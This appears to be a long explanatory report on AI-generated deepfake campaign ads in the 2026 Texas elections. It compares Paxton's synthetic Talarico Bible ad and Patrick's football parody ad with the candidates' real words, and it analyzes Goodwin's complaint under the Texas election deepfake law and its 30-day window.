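Talarico has said more than once that America isn't a Christian nation. The Christian Post's *James Talarico says 'America isn't a Christian nation'* quotes him saying so on a podcast in January, and ChurchLeaders' *James Talarico, Lauren Boebert Debate Church-State Issues on ‘Bill Maher’* reports that he repeated it on Bill Maher's television show on February 20. On the podcast, he immediately added that Americans are free to be Christian, Muslim, Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Buddhist, agnostic or atheist. He also said that he saw Jesus's teachings in the Declaration of Independence and the Constitution, and he called the form of government they created "profoundly Christian."

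Leaving this out makes Talarico sound hostile to religion, when he was arguing that the state should not favor one, but it does not reverse his position. Paxton has written that the United States was "founded on the rock of Biblical Truth," and the two men disagreed about how much government should promote Christianity. This line comes closer than any other in the ad to fairly describing a real difference between them.

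**God as nonbinary.** In March, the Texas Tribune (2026) described the original speech, in which Talarico opposed a bill that would have required students to play on school sports teams matching their biological sex. He accused Republican colleagues of twisting the Bible to "justify hurting children" and cited Genesis to support his view that God is "both masculine and feminine, and everything in between." He concluded from this that trans children are also made in God's image.

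Paxton's campaign changed only one word of the remark, from "is" to "was," but made a larger change to its setting. On the House floor, Talarico was interpreting Genesis, as preachers and politicians often do. The ad presents his interpretation as the text of the Bible, in place of the first verse. The Advocate, drawing on The Texas Observer, pointed out that he meant that God transcends gender, which is consistent with mainline Protestantism, the older and generally more liberal group of denominations that includes his own. Many Christians who would never use the word "nonbinary" also believe that God is neither a man nor a woman.

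The ad's line that God is not a Christian comes from a sermon with almost the same title, "God Is Not Christian: Confronting Christian Nationalism." Wheeler reports in *Talarico Says 'God Is Not A Christian' In Unearthed Sermon* that Talarico also said God is not a Presbyterian, Talarico's own denomination, and not a noun at all. He meant that God is bigger than any religion. The ad's shortened version makes it sound as though he had put God on a side other than Christianity's.

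Here too, a longer quotation would not necessarily have helped Talarico. An evangelical who heard the whole sermon might have been angrier than one who saw the ad. In the sermon, he read out a list of jokes about why beer is better than religion, including one about laws against forcing beer on minors. He also spoke of "so many pathways to the sacred," which Wheeler took as a rejection of the teaching in John's Gospel that Christ is the only way to God.

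**Jesus as a radical feminist.** Talarico used this phrase in a sermon after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the decision that had protected abortion rights nationwide. He began his argument with Mary, saying "We only have Jesus because a woman consented to creating him," according to The New American, a conservative magazine hostile to him. Blaze Media's *Jesus was not ‘a feminist’*, which attacks what seems to be the same sermon, quotes him as saying that Jesus showed his feminism through his actions, because he kept subverting the gender norms of the first century. So the phrase is real, and neither outlet had reason to soften it. In the ad, the synthetic Talarico says it partway through one of the best-known verses in the New Testament and gives no reasons for it, whereas in the sermon it summed up a reading of the Gospels that listeners could accept or reject.

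**Jesus and worship.** The script paraphrases this remark closely but stops too early. Talarico's next sentence was "All He asks is that we follow him," and he went on to talk about loving the outcast and welcoming the stranger. He was saying that Jesus demanded conduct rather than worship. A Lutheran blogger, in *Jesus Never Said, “Worship me.” A Response to James Talarico's Comments* (2026), judged the statement "literally true," since Jesus never gives such a command in the Bible, but thought it misleading because the Gospels describe several people worshiping Jesus without any rebuke from him. Christians have long argued about points like this, which would be hard to tell from the ad alone. The blogger took Talarico to be a sincere opponent in that argument.

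**Six genders.** The campaign altered this line more than any other. In April 2021, Talarico asked state Representative Cole Hefner, the author of another bill on school sports, how the bill would treat intersex children, whose chromosomes or anatomy do not fit the usual definitions of male and female. Talarico said that science recognizes six biological sexes, adding that this had "surprised me, too." He also said that sex is a spectrum, then listed chromosomal variations.

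He was therefore talking about biological sex, while "gender" usually refers to identity or social role. He also did not mention God or creation. His own claim was imprecise, since biologists do not normally count such variations as additional sexes, and he later retreated from it. He told CBS in May, "I know there are two sexes, men and women," and added that a very small percentage of people have chromosomal abnormalities and deserve respect, according to The Daily Signal's *Talarico Distances Himself From ‘Cringey’ Comments Ahead of Midterms*.

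Republicans had changed "sexes" to "genders" before the ad. In March the White House aide Stephen Miller asked which of the six genders Talarico was, and Trump has also claimed that Talarico believes in six. Michigan Public's *What it means to be a man is a theme in Texas* (2026), an account of Paxton's attacks, traced the nickname "Six-gender Jimmy" to the committee debate. When Republicans used the phrase themselves, voters could tell that it was an opponent's summary of Talarico's views, but the ad made it look like a quotation by having the synthetic Talarico say it.

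### Fake passages or his own words

Descriptions of the ad seem to contradict each other. The San Antonio Current called the readings "fake passages from the Bible," and The Advocate called the attack "literally fake," but the BlazeTV host Pat Gray said the lines "are all things that James Talarico has actually said."

The critics are right that Talarico never gave this reading. No Bible contains these verses, and a generative model produced the face and voice. But Paxton's campaign did not invent the ideas in the verses, as someone told only that the passages were fake might assume. Talarico did say that God is nonbinary and that he was a Christian who hated Christianity.

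Gray's description is accurate for part of the script. The synthetic Talarico speaks 65 words, and 17 of them are in sentences that the real Talarico spoke in that form, the lines about hating Christianity and about a Christian nation. For the rest, the campaign put his phrases into biblical sentences or paraphrased him. The paraphrase is close in the line about worship but bad in the line about six genders, so Gray's "all" is wrong for at least that line.

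Gray did concede that Talarico had said these things "just not right after each other." That concession matters more than Gray seemed to think. Talarico spoke about school sports, abortion, and the separation of church and state in different places, and someone could agree with him about one of these and not the others. Read out in a row from a Bible, the remarks sound like the creed of a new religion with Talarico as its prophet. Blaze Media's own article called the speech a "fictional monologue" directly after saying that Paxton was using Talarico's words against him. Both descriptions are defensible, because the campaign put the speech together mostly from Talarico's vocabulary.

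The Republican committee's ad in March was easier to defend on this point, because most of its script came straight from Talarico's posts.

### Reactions to the ad

Ennis, speaking for Talarico's campaign, told the San Antonio Current that Paxton and his "billionaire backers" were using deepfakes "to literally put words in James' mouth because they can't rely on facts." He is right that the ad put words in Talarico's mouth, but his explanation is weaker, since Paxton's campaign had plenty of facts to rely on, including recordings of most of what it wanted to attack. Ennis's statement did not go through the remarks or defend them, and Talarico's campaign did not respond to The Advocate.

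Talarico gave most of his explanations before the ad came out, and his tone changed over the year. In February he told The Texas Tribune that anyone with a problem should "take it up with the Apostle Paul," who wrote that in Christ there is neither male nor female. After the March primary he told The New York Times that he stood by the principles behind his old remarks but would probably have "said them differently." The Daily Wire reported that in the CBS interview in May he admitted that some of his comments on faith had "missed the mark" and called the one about God "intentionally provocative." At other times he dismissed the criticism, saying he had been quoted out of context.

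After those answers, Talarico could not credibly claim that Paxton had invented the quotations. His campaign objected to the technology instead. This was sensible because an objection to fake video is brief and does not depend on what anyone thinks of his views. A line-by-line rebuttal would have required him to spend the fall explaining chromosomes and the theology of worship.

FactCheck.org, a project of the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, examined the ad a week after its release. *Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity* (Gore, 2026) found that the AI version of Talarico repeated several statements the real Talarico had made, and that some lacked context. This finding is milder than The Advocate's verdict, but it counts against the defense that the campaign simply let Talarico speak for himself.

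Gore and The Advocate reached different judgments partly because they were judging different things. Fact-checkers usually assess whether a claim is true, and Talarico did call God nonbinary. But a video also implies that the event it shows took place on camera. The ad can be mostly right about Talarico's opinions and entirely wrong about the event, and a rating of the quotations alone would miss that second error.

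Conservative commentators mostly treated the use of AI as a detail. After playing the ad, Gray said, "A little AI action there," and predicted that Democrats would "scream" about it. Giatti's headline presented the content as "Talarico's own claims" about God and Jesus. People who already found the remarks offensive objected to the theology, so it made little difference to them who had spoken the words on screen.

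The Advocate asked Paxton's campaign why it had manufactured footage instead of using authentic video and Talarico's actual words in context. The campaign did not respond. It could have found real footage for several of the lines. The statement about a Christian nation was on national television, and both the House speech and the sermon about Jesus and feminism had gone viral online.

An earlier Paxton ad used six real video clips of Talarico, and the Dallas Observer found that the campaign had cut those misleadingly too. The worst case was a clip from a 2023 podcast interview in which he said "I love the trans children." Real footage would therefore not have guaranteed a fair ad, but it would have shown Talarico in several rooms and at different ages, so viewers could have seen that they were watching excerpts.

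The ad probably used AI for practical reasons. No clip existed of Talarico saying "six genders," because he had not said it. The remark about hating Christianity came from an audio recording, which would have been dull on television. Most importantly, the joke about the invented Bible depended on someone reading it, and editing real video could not have produced that scene.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Axios that Paxton would probably have been "better served just letting the quotes speak for themselves," because voters in both parties distrust AI and he risked becoming a target of that distrust. The two sentences Talarico had really spoken were among the strongest in the ad, and Paxton could have played the recordings. By having a synthetic Talarico say them instead, he also let Ennis dismiss the whole ad as fake without discussing either one.

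## Patrick's ads placing Democrats at football games

Patrick's campaign made up nearly everything in its ad, whereas Paxton's built its script largely from things Talarico had said. On September 5, the Saturday of Labor Day weekend, Patrick posted an ad on X that put AI-generated versions of Goodwin, Hinojosa and Talarico at college football games, where each spoils the fun. As Priest (2026) reported in *Texas college football brands used in Dan Patrick's AI campaign ad*, the caption invited viewers to look at "the failed playbook Goodwin and her socialist squad have for Texas."

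### The three scenes

The 50-second ad has a scene at each of three public universities. At a simulated University of Texas (UT) Longhorns game, a synthetic Goodwin writes down ideas for new taxes on brisket and Longhorn merchandise, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas universities limit their brands in political ads* (2026), a reprint of Priest's article. The San Antonio Current also listed a soda tax, a happiness tax and a "nostalgia surcharge." When the crowd chants "Texas," the synthetic Goodwin says, "They should be chanting taxes instead!"

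The ad then moves to Texas Tech, where fans greet each other with "Guns Up," a hand sign in the shape of a pistol. The school's mascot is the Masked Rider, a student who rides a black horse. An AI-generated Hinojosa demands to see gun permits from the rider and from the fans making the sign.

At a Texas A&M game, an AI-generated Talarico eats tofu and calls the 12th Man tradition "so gendered." The 12th Man is A&M's name for its fans, and students stand throughout the game to show they are ready to join the 11 players on the field. The AI-generated Talarico stays seated while everyone around him stands.

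### What the jokes exaggerate

Neither Priest nor the San Antonio Current traced the taxes to anything Goodwin had proposed. The subject suited Patrick, though, because he had long campaigned on cutting taxes, and the joke presents Goodwin as his opposite, a politician who sees a happy crowd and thinks of something to tax. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that he once waved handfuls of $100 bills in a television interview to promote his property tax plan. In his *2024 Interim Legislative Charges*, a list of topics for Senate committees to study between sessions, Patrick asked what it would cost to eliminate all property taxes.

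No government could collect a happiness tax, but a soda tax is believable because Philadelphia and several other American cities have one. A viewer who knew little about Goodwin could reasonably wonder whether she wanted one too.

The Texas Tech scene exaggerates the Democratic Party's position on guns more than Hinojosa's own, and the joke would have worked about as well with almost any other Democrat. In 2021, Texas stopped requiring most adults to have a permit to carry a handgun, and most Democrats in the Texas House voted against the change. The ad exaggerates their support for gun regulation to include regulating a hand gesture.

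The line about the 12th Man most resembles something its target had said. One AI ad had already focused on his phrase "neighbors with a uterus," which PolitiFact discussed, and by September Republicans had been attacking his remarks about gender for months. The campaign invented the football complaint but imitated a way of speaking that many voters already associated with him. The tofu makes him look out of place in a state that prizes its barbecue.

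The football ad is harder to fact-check than "King James" because no recording or document exists to compare with claims like the brisket tax. A reporter could compare the invented Bible in Paxton's ad with Talarico's sermons and show which words the campaign had changed. The football ad is further from the truth, since it attributes to Goodwin a list of proposals she never made, but it was also easier for its targets to answer. Goodwin could simply deny all of it, whereas Talarico had to explain what he meant by six sexes. But solemnly denying a tax on nostalgia can make a candidate sound like the humorless character in the ad.

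A parody also works best when the audience knows the original. Talarico was by then one of the most heavily advertised politicians in the country, so Texans could compare the AI-generated version with the real one. Goodwin had far less money for advertising, so some voters may have seen the AI-generated version of her before seeing the real Goodwin speak.

### The missing label and the second ad

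The ad identified Patrick's campaign as its sponsor but had no disclosure label. Priest, a reporter who covered the ad in detail, wrote only that it "appears to be" AI-generated and did not have confirmation from the campaign of how it was made. The post had more than 907,000 views by September 11. X counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, so fewer people than that watched the ad, and some of them were surely outside Texas.

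Since June, Patrick's campaign had released numerous ads that used AI, often targeting Talarico. *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads* (Leggio, 2026) reports that two of the campaign's ads showed an AI-generated Goodwin. It does not describe the second ad or mention whether it had a label, so it is unclear whether that ad had a football setting. The second ad was probably not the August ad that first named Goodwin, because that one appeared to use archival footage of her. Both ads with the AI-generated Goodwin disappeared from Patrick's X account on September 20, the day after Goodwin filed a police complaint about them.

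### Goodwin's response

Goodwin first responded in a Facebook video on September 8, three days after the post. She said that Patrick had no factual case against her and was using AI to invent remarks for her instead. Talarico's spokesman said almost the same about Paxton's ad, but the criticism fits Patrick's ad better because his campaign gave Goodwin lines with no known source.

In a phone call with the San Antonio Current, she called the ad a sign of desperation and said she had no need to make negative AI ads herself. Her platform already appealed to voters, she said, "so I don't really need to lie." She also argued that ads like Patrick's make it hard for viewers to tell fact from fiction. Amy Kristin Sanders, a professor of media law at Penn State, made a broader argument about the year's Texas ads, telling Shamy that synthetic content "messes with people's traditional sense of what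 they can trust." On that view, a deepfake can do harm even when nobody believes it, because people who see many deepfakes may start to doubt real footage.

### The campaign's parody defense

Patrick's campaign spokesman, Allen Blakemore, called the ads "an obvious parody produced to entertain" in a statement to The New York Times that Leggio quoted. "No reasonable person could view it any other way," Blakemore said. He added that the campaign had not published any of the parodies within 30 days of the election, a separate argument that depends on the wording of the Texas deepfake law.

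This is largely convincing as a description of the scenes. Hardly anyone would believe that a candidate for governor had stopped a masked student on a horse and asked for a gun permit. The football ad has nothing as ordinary as the Republican committee's March ad, which showed Talarico talking calmly to the camera, as politicians often do. The jokes also get sillier as the ad goes on, which helps viewers who are unsure at first see that the scenes aren't real.

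The San Antonio Current cited a survey in which fewer than 0.1 percent of respondents could reliably identify deepfakes. This is weak evidence against Blakemore because the survey tested whether people can spot synthetic footage, and nobody has to inspect the picture to see that a happiness tax is a joke. The survey also came from iProov, a company that sells identity verification and so benefits from worry about fakes. A more relevant finding is that 39 percent of respondents aged 65 and over had never heard of deepfakes. People who don't know that such video exists can recognize the ad as fake only if the scene is absurd, and a short clip of Goodwin proposing a soda tax, cut from the rest and reposted, is not very absurd.

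The "produced to entertain" defense is weaker as an explanation of the ad's purpose, and at best a partial one. The caption told viewers they were about to see the Democrats' "playbook" for Texas. A viewer could understand every joke and still conclude that Goodwin would raise taxes, which is presumably what the campaign wanted. Political cartoons also use jokes to persuade, and few people would ban them.

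Patrick has said something similar about his own methods. He was a flamboyant sportscaster in Houston more than 40 years ago, and The Texas Tribune described him wearing a large cowboy hat and painting himself blue on air to support the Oilers, then the city's football team. As an elected official, he piled $1 million on a table to protest state spending. In a 2025 interview, he defended his videos confronting lottery and cannabis retailers as more than "theatrics for theatrics' sake." The football ad fits this career, and by his own account he uses theatrics to get people to listen to his argument.

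### The dispute over the universities' brands

Several Democrats objected to the ad on a different ground, that Patrick had used the universities' names and symbols. All three schools restrict this:

- Texas A&M prohibits the use of its symbols, uniforms, landmarks and athletics to support political candidates. "12th Man" is part of its registered trademark.
- Texas Tech requires written permission before anyone uses its trademarks in connection with a candidate. They include "Guns Up" and several designs of the Masked Rider.
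- UT does not allow unlicensed advertisers to use its trademarks, such as the Longhorn silhouette.

Goodwin told the San Antonio Current that Democratic colleagues had alerted UT to the use of its brand without written consent. State Representative Terry Canales, a Democrat from Edinburg, wrote to the presidents of all three universities to ask whether they had authorized the ad and, if not, what they would do about it. His chief of staff told Priest that Canales wanted the schools to seek the ad's removal if they had not approved it. Texas A&M soon wrote back to promise a review, while Canales had heard nothing from UT or Texas Tech by September 11. None of the universities answered the Tribune's repeated questions, and Patrick's campaign did not say whether it had asked for permission.

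Andrew Cates, a Texas campaign and election lawyer, told Priest he would be surprised if the schools asked Patrick to take the ad down, because "they have a lot to lose politically and financially." As president of the Senate, Patrick had significant influence over the schools' state funding, and he had repeatedly threatened it while pressing them to drop policies he called "woke."

Two of the universities had recently been much firmer with people who had less power. In May, the Texas A&M System sent a cease-and-desist letter to a Muslim education organization in North Texas that called itself "TexAM University." In July, UT sued a Corpus Christi meat market over its use of the Longhorn silhouette, after sending a demand letter and trying repeatedly to settle. UT argued that the shop could confuse customers, was profiting from the university's goodwill and was causing the university to lose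 control over its reputation.

The universities' legal position against Patrick was probably weaker than in the other cases, though the comparison makes their silence look political. A shop that puts a Longhorn on its sign is selling something, and an organization called TexAM could be mistaken for part of the university. Few viewers would think UT had endorsed an ad in which a politician taxes its merchandise. Courts also tend to give political speech more protection than commercial signs. A university's own policy does not automatically bind an outside campaign, so the school might have to rely on trademark law. UT's strongest argument would have been the one about its reputation, because the ad attached its football team to one side of an election.

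State law also bars public universities from using their resources to support a candidate. Cates said the schools' appearance in the ad did not by itself show a violation, because the law restricts what universities do, not how campaigns use their imagery. It would matter if university employees or resources had helped make the ad, but the schools did not answer that question either.

### Patrick's record on deepfakes

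In April 2024, Patrick asked the Senate Committee on Criminal Justice to study how predators use deepfakes and AI "to harm or exploit children." He also asked it to recommend further legislation and to monitor House Bill 2700, a 2023 law that widened the definition of child pornography to include AI-generated material that uses a real child's image (KERA News, 2024). The committee's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2024) scheduled a hearing on the subject for June 6. KERA News (2024) reported that senators heard from police, technology experts and child welfare advocates.

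The Legislature went further in 2025, creating an offense for obscene material that appears to depict a child and passing measures on artificial intimate images and computer-generated children. In March 2026, Patrick used his *2026 Interim Legislative Charges* to tell the same committee to monitor how these laws were working and recommend improvements.

The San Antonio Current argued that Patrick's use of deepfakes to "trick voters" raised questions about how serious he was about regulating them. That criticism is unfair when applied to sexual images. The laws on those images protect children and other people from sexual exploitation, and a joke about a politician at a football game doesn't sexually exploit anyone. A person can consistently want prison for people who make sexual deepfakes and legal protection for political jokes, as many defenders of free speech do.

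Another of his 2024 charges is harder to reconcile with the ads. He asked the Business and Commerce Committee to propose any changes in the law needed to protect the state's radio, television, music and film industries "against unauthorized use by AI." He was presumably concerned that AI companies or their users would take performers' work or likenesses without permission, and his own campaign used three politicians' likenesses without their permission. The two cases differ, though, because singers make their living from their voices and candidates for office have to put up with more mockery than most people.

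Patrick's record on election deepfakes is mixed. Texas has had a law against some deceptive election videos since 2019, although the San Antonio Current wrote that no laws regulate AI in political ads. The law passed the Senate while Patrick presided there. In his 2024 charge on election security, he named "Big Tech" and foreign entities as threats but did not mention deepfakes. In 2025, the House passed a bill to require disclosure labels, but the Senate never assigned it to a committee, the Dallas Observer reported. If it had become law, Patrick's campaign might have had to label the football ad.

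## The Texas deepfake law and Goodwin's complaint against Patrick

Texas has had a criminal law against some election deepfakes since 2019, and Goodwin relied on it when she went to the police about Patrick's ads. Her case was weak, mainly because the law covers only videos published within 30 days of an election, and Patrick posted the football ad 59 days before the November 3 election.

### What the law prohibits

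Lawmakers passed the measure as Senate Bill 751, and it took effect on September 1, 2019. Texas was the first state to restrict deepfakes in campaign ads, according to Digital Watch's *Deepfakes in campaign ads expose limits of Texas election law*. The new offense went into section 255.004 of the Texas Legislature's *Election Code*, an older section about people who disguise the source of a campaign message. Subsection (d) sets out the offense, and subsection (e) defines "deep fake video." To convict someone, a prosecutor has to prove that:

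- the person created a video that appears to show a real person "performing an action that did not occur in reality";
- the creator made the video with the intent to deceive;
- the person meant to "injure a candidate or influence the result of an election"; and
- the person caused the video's publication or distribution within 30 days of an election.

Every campaign ad aims to influence an election, so that requirement excludes almost none of them. Intent to deceive is much harder to prove, because it concerns what the makers had in mind. A prosecutor would look for evidence such as emails between the campaign and its ad firm, or a decision to leave off a label.

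The same person must both create the video and cause its publication, so a supporter who only reposts someone else's deepfake commits no offense. Campaigns often have a consultant do one and a staff member do the other, but dividing the work would not necessarily protect them. Section 1.018 of the Texas *Election Code* applies the Penal Code's general rules on criminal responsibility to election offenses, so a candidate who directs a consultant to commit an offense can be guilty of it too.

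Neither subsection mentions AI, so an editor who used older special effects could break the law, and arguably so could a campaign that hired a look-alike actor. But the definition covers only video. It excludes robocalls in a cloned voice and still images like the female version of Talarico that Abbott shared in June. Andrew Cates, the election lawyer who commented on the universities' brands, raised this gap at a Texas House committee hearing in April 2024. Guidry's *TEXAS DID IT FIRST* recounts that he suggested extending the law beyond video and increasing its penalties.

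The law has no exception for ads with a disclosure label. A clear label would be good evidence that the maker did not intend to deceive, but a faint one in the corner would be much weaker evidence. Accurate words are not a complete defense either, because the legal test is whether the action shown took place.

An offense under section 255.004 is a Class A misdemeanor, punishable in Texas by up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $4,000. The section gives candidates no right to sue, so Goodwin could use it only to report a crime, not to ask a judge to order the ads taken down.

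The San Antonio Current overlooked this law when it wrote that no laws regulate AI in political ads. The mistake is understandable because the law is so narrow that it would have covered few of the AI ads Texans saw in 2026. Another section of the same chapter requires political ads to name their sponsor, as Patrick's did, but not to disclose the use of AI.

### The complaint

Goodwin filed her complaint with the Travis County Sheriff's Office on Saturday, September 19, along with an affidavit. Leggio reported that Goodwin swore in it that she had not done or said the things in the video and that the person who appeared to be her "was not actually me." The affidavit is evidence that the scene never took place, but Patrick's campaign did not contest that.

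The affidavit was less precise about intent. Goodwin accused Patrick of posting the video to deceive Texans, injure a candidate "or influence the result of an election," as though any one of these would be enough. The law requires intent to deceive and at least one of the other two. She also accused him of posting the video, but the law requires the accused to have created it as well. These gaps did not invalidate the complaint, which only had to give investigators a reason to look into the matter, but they concerned the parts of the offense that would be hardest to prove.

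Much of the affidavit's language would fit in a campaign statement. Goodwin called Patrick's behavior "outrageous" and "criminal" and declared that "no one is above the law in Texas." She wrote that it was "unconscionable" to allow the videos to stay online when mail ballots were about to go out.

Sophia Mirto, Goodwin's communications director, said the ads were still public when Goodwin filed the complaint and were gone the next day. Mirto said that taking them down "seems like an admission of guilt" and that Patrick was "still avoiding debates." The removal is weak evidence of guilt, because a cautious lawyer would also advise an innocent client to take the ads down, especially when the last 30 days before the election were two weeks away.

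Blakemore, Patrick's spokesman, responded that the ads were obvious parodies and that the campaign had not published any of them within 30 days of the election. The second answer is stronger.

### When the 30 days began

Blakemore's answer depends on counting back 30 days from election day, November 3, to October 4. Goodwin counted back from October 19, the first day of in-person early voting, to September 19. She filed her complaint on the first day she could make this argument, so she had probably worked out the date.

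| Date | Event | Days before election day | Days before early voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 5 | Patrick posts the football ad | 59 | 44 |
| September 19 | Goodwin files her complaint | 45 | 30 |
| September 20 | The two ads disappear from Patrick's account | 44 | 29 |
| October 4 | The window opens, counting from election day | 30 | 15 |
| October 19 | In-person early voting begins | 15 | 0 |

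Goodwin's reading has some support in the code. The general definitions include terms such as "general election" and "special election" but not "election" on its own. Elsewhere, lawmakers sometimes wrote "election day" when they meant the day itself, as in the deadlines for making election records public, and they could have done the same in the deepfake law. Her reading also fits the law's purpose, since a deepfake can mislead someone who votes on October 19 as easily as someone who votes on November 3. If the window opens on October 4, it protects the earliest in-person voters for only 15 days.

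But most of the code fits Blakemore's reading better. The code defines a general election as one that "regularly recurs at fixed dates," which describes an election day more naturally than several weeks of voting. The strongest evidence is Section 255.002, which is in the same chapter as the deepfake law and limits what radio and television stations may charge for political ads during the 60 days before a general election. If an election began with early voting, that period would end on October 18, and stations could charge campaigns more during the last two weeks of the race. Lawmakers probably did not mean to lift the limit when campaigns want it most.

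Goodwin's reading also has no obvious limit. She mentioned mail ballots as well as early voting, and federal law requires states to send ballots to military and overseas voters at least 45 days before a federal election. In 2026 that deadline fell on September 19. If the election began when the first ballots went out, the window would have opened on August 20, and the football ad would have been inside it from the start. That would have helped Goodwin more than her own argument did, but few readers would expect "within 30 days of an election" to include August.

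Even if a court found the word "election" ambiguous, Patrick would probably benefit. The Code Construction Act, which governs how courts interpret the Election Code, requires them to resolve ambiguities in most criminal laws outside the Penal Code in favor of the accused. Goodwin could point to a 2021 provision that requires public officials to construe the Election Code strictly, in line with aims that include reducing fraud in the conduct of elections. But that provision seems to be about how officials run elections, not about misleading ads.

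### Whether leaving a video online counts as publishing it

Patrick posted the football ad on September 5, two weeks before the window opened even by Goodwin's count from early voting. She therefore also had to argue that he was still publishing it on September 19 because he had left it on his account.

The argument makes sense in ordinary terms. X sends a copy of a video to each new viewer, and the account owner can stop this by deleting the post. Someone who first saw the ad on September 19 received it that day. The law covers both videos that a person publishes and videos that a person causes others to distribute, and the second category may include an old post that a platform keeps showing.

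A neighboring section suggests otherwise. Section 255.001, which requires ads to name their sponsors, makes it unlawful to "continue to use" an ad that lacks the required notice, but the deepfake offense has no similar wording. Lawmakers amended both sections in 2019, so they had an example of how to cover an ad already in circulation. Defamation law also favors Patrick. Courts generally treat a web post as published once, on the day it goes up, because otherwise the deadline for suing would never pass. That reason does not apply to a criminal law with a 30-day window, but a judge would probably find the comparison useful.

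A campaign that reposted an old video in October, or paid to promote it, would have a much weaker defense because it would have taken a new step to show it to voters. Patrick's campaign is not known to have done either with the two ads that showed Goodwin.

The removal of the ads on September 20 matters more to the question of timing than to the question of guilt. Had the ads stayed up past October 4, Goodwin would have needed only the argument about continuing publication. Because they came down earlier, she also needed her count from early voting, and even then the ads would have been inside the window for two days at most. A charge of attempt would face a similar problem. A prosecutor would have to show that Patrick meant the ads to circulate inside the window, and he took them down before it opened under the usual count.

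### Parody and the intent to deceive

Even if a court accepted Goodwin's dates, a prosecutor would have to prove that the campaign made the video to deceive. Blakemore's parody defense is about what a reasonable viewer would believe, but the offense depends on the creator's intent. Viewers' likely beliefs can still be evidence of intent, because a jury would have little reason to think that the makers hoped to fool people with a scene that hardly anyone could take for real.

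Guidry called the requirement "crucial" because it keeps parody and satire outside the law. The football ad as a whole probably does fall outside it, because a campaign that wanted to fool people could easily have invented something more believable. The missing label is some evidence against Patrick, although comedians rarely label their sketches either.

Goodwin's better argument would have been that the ad deceived viewers about her policies, even if they knew the football game was synthetic. The definition does not specify what the deception must be about, but it ties the intent to deceive to a video of an action that never occurred, which suggests that the creator must want viewers to believe the action took place. Under a broader reading, the offense would depend on whether an ad misrepresented an opponent's platform, and many ordinary attack ads would raise that question if they included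 any staged footage. Courts would be reluctant to restrict political speech that much.

News accounts did not describe Patrick's second ad with a synthetic Goodwin, so it is impossible to judge whether the parody defense fits it. A calm scene of her announcing a tax increase would be far harder to defend as parody than a scene about a happiness tax at a football game.

### Who could investigate and prosecute Patrick

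The Travis County Sheriff's Office was a natural place to complain because the county includes Austin, the state capital, but a Travis County prosecutor might not have been able to bring the case. Under section 251.004 of the Texas Legislature's *Election Code*, a campaign offense by a Texas resident must be prosecuted in the county where the defendant lives.

Another law also sends cases against state officials to their home counties. FindLaw's *Offenses Against Public Administration* reproduces a Government Code section that groups campaign offenses connected with a race for state office with other crimes by state officials. The Public Integrity Unit of the Texas Rangers, part of the state police, can investigate these crimes, and it refers a case to a local prosecutor if it finds reasonable suspicion. The Texas Legislature's *Tex. Gov't Code § 411.0256* places the prosecution in the county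 where the defendant lived at the time of the offense. Before the Legislature created this system in 2015, the district attorney of heavily Democratic Travis County handled many of the cases against state officials.

Working in Austin would not make Patrick a resident of Travis County. The Election Code defines residence as a person's home and fixed place of habitation, to which they intend to return after any temporary absence. Patrick represented a Houston-area district in the state Senate before he became lieutenant governor, so his home county was probably not Travis. The sheriff could have passed the complaint to the Rangers or to a prosecutor elsewhere, but Goodwin could not select that prosecutor by choosing where to file.

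The local prosecutor would not have needed permission from the Texas Ethics Commission, which enforces the state's campaign laws through civil penalties. The case of Robbie Gail Charette, a candidate for a county judgeship, had left this in doubt until a year earlier. A grand jury indicted her on four charges, one of which concerned the true source of a campaign communication (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Charette argued that prosecutors could not proceed because the commission had never referred the case to them, according to a summary by the Texas State Prosecuting Attorney. In September 2024 the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, agreed with her.

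On rehearing in August 2025, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals (2025) found "no such categorical bar" in the state constitution or statutes and withdrew its earlier opinion. Lowrey (2025), in *Texas High Court Takes Down Hurdle On Campaign Prosecutions*, described this as a reversal of the court's own recent ruling. If the 2024 ruling had stood, Goodwin would have had to start with the commission, whose process could easily have lasted beyond the election.

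The attorney general could not have taken over the case on his own initiative. The same court held in 2021 that the office has no independent power to prosecute election offenses, as the National Association of Attorneys General explained in *Texas Court of Criminal Appeals Rules that Attorney General May Not Prosecute* (2022). This also avoided an awkward situation in 2026, when the attorney general was Paxton, who was running on the same Republican ticket as Patrick and had released a deepfake of his own.

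Neither the sheriff nor any prosecutor appears to have acted publicly on Goodwin's complaint, and it had not led to charges by early December. Texas prosecutors generally have two years to bring a misdemeanor charge, so they still had time to file one, but the problem with the dates gave them a good reason not to.

Nobody appears to have faced charges under the deepfake provision since it took effect in 2019. One ad from the March primaries may have come closer to the offense than Patrick's did. Kat Wall's video of Angelia Orr with Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping concerned a Texas House seat, and the window before that primary opened on February 1. If Wall published the video after that date, the main obstacle to a charge would have been showing intent to deceive, which would have been hard because the narrator said at the end that the ad was an AI parody.

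### Why the law did not reach Paxton's ad

News reports, including Digital Watch's, usually explain that the Texas deepfake law applies only to state races. That limit comes from the Texas Election Code, although the Federal Election Campaign Act also overrides some state rules for federal campaigns. Section 251.006 of the code provides that Title 15, which contains the deepfake law, "does not apply to a candidate" for federal office, except for a duty to send the state copies of federal filings. The exclusion is decades older than the deepfake law. The Texas Ethics Commission's *Texas Regulations § 20.11 Federal Candidates and Officeholders* has contained a matching rule since 1993.

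The offense did not apply to Paxton because he was a candidate for the U.S. Senate, so a court would not have needed to decide whether federal law preempts the Texas statute. If lawmakers removed the exclusion for federal candidates, a court would have to decide that question.

The exclusion is narrower than the phrase "state races" suggests, because it covers candidates for federal office but does not mention super PACs, party committees or nonprofits. Read literally, the law could apply to an outside group that published a deepfake of Talarico in October, though the group would probably argue that federal law preempts the Texas law. A consultant who made a video for Paxton is not a candidate either, but a court might well extend the exclusion to people working for the candidate's campaign.

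Patrick had no such protection, because he was running for state office. The exclusion depends on who is accused, not on who appears in the ad, so the Talarico scene in the football ad was open to the same kind of complaint as the Goodwin scene.

If Paxton had been running for another term as attorney general, his ad would have easily met some of the requirements. Talarico never read from the invented Bible, so the video shows a real person doing something he never did, even though several of the lines are accurate quotations. Paxton also plainly meant to influence the election.

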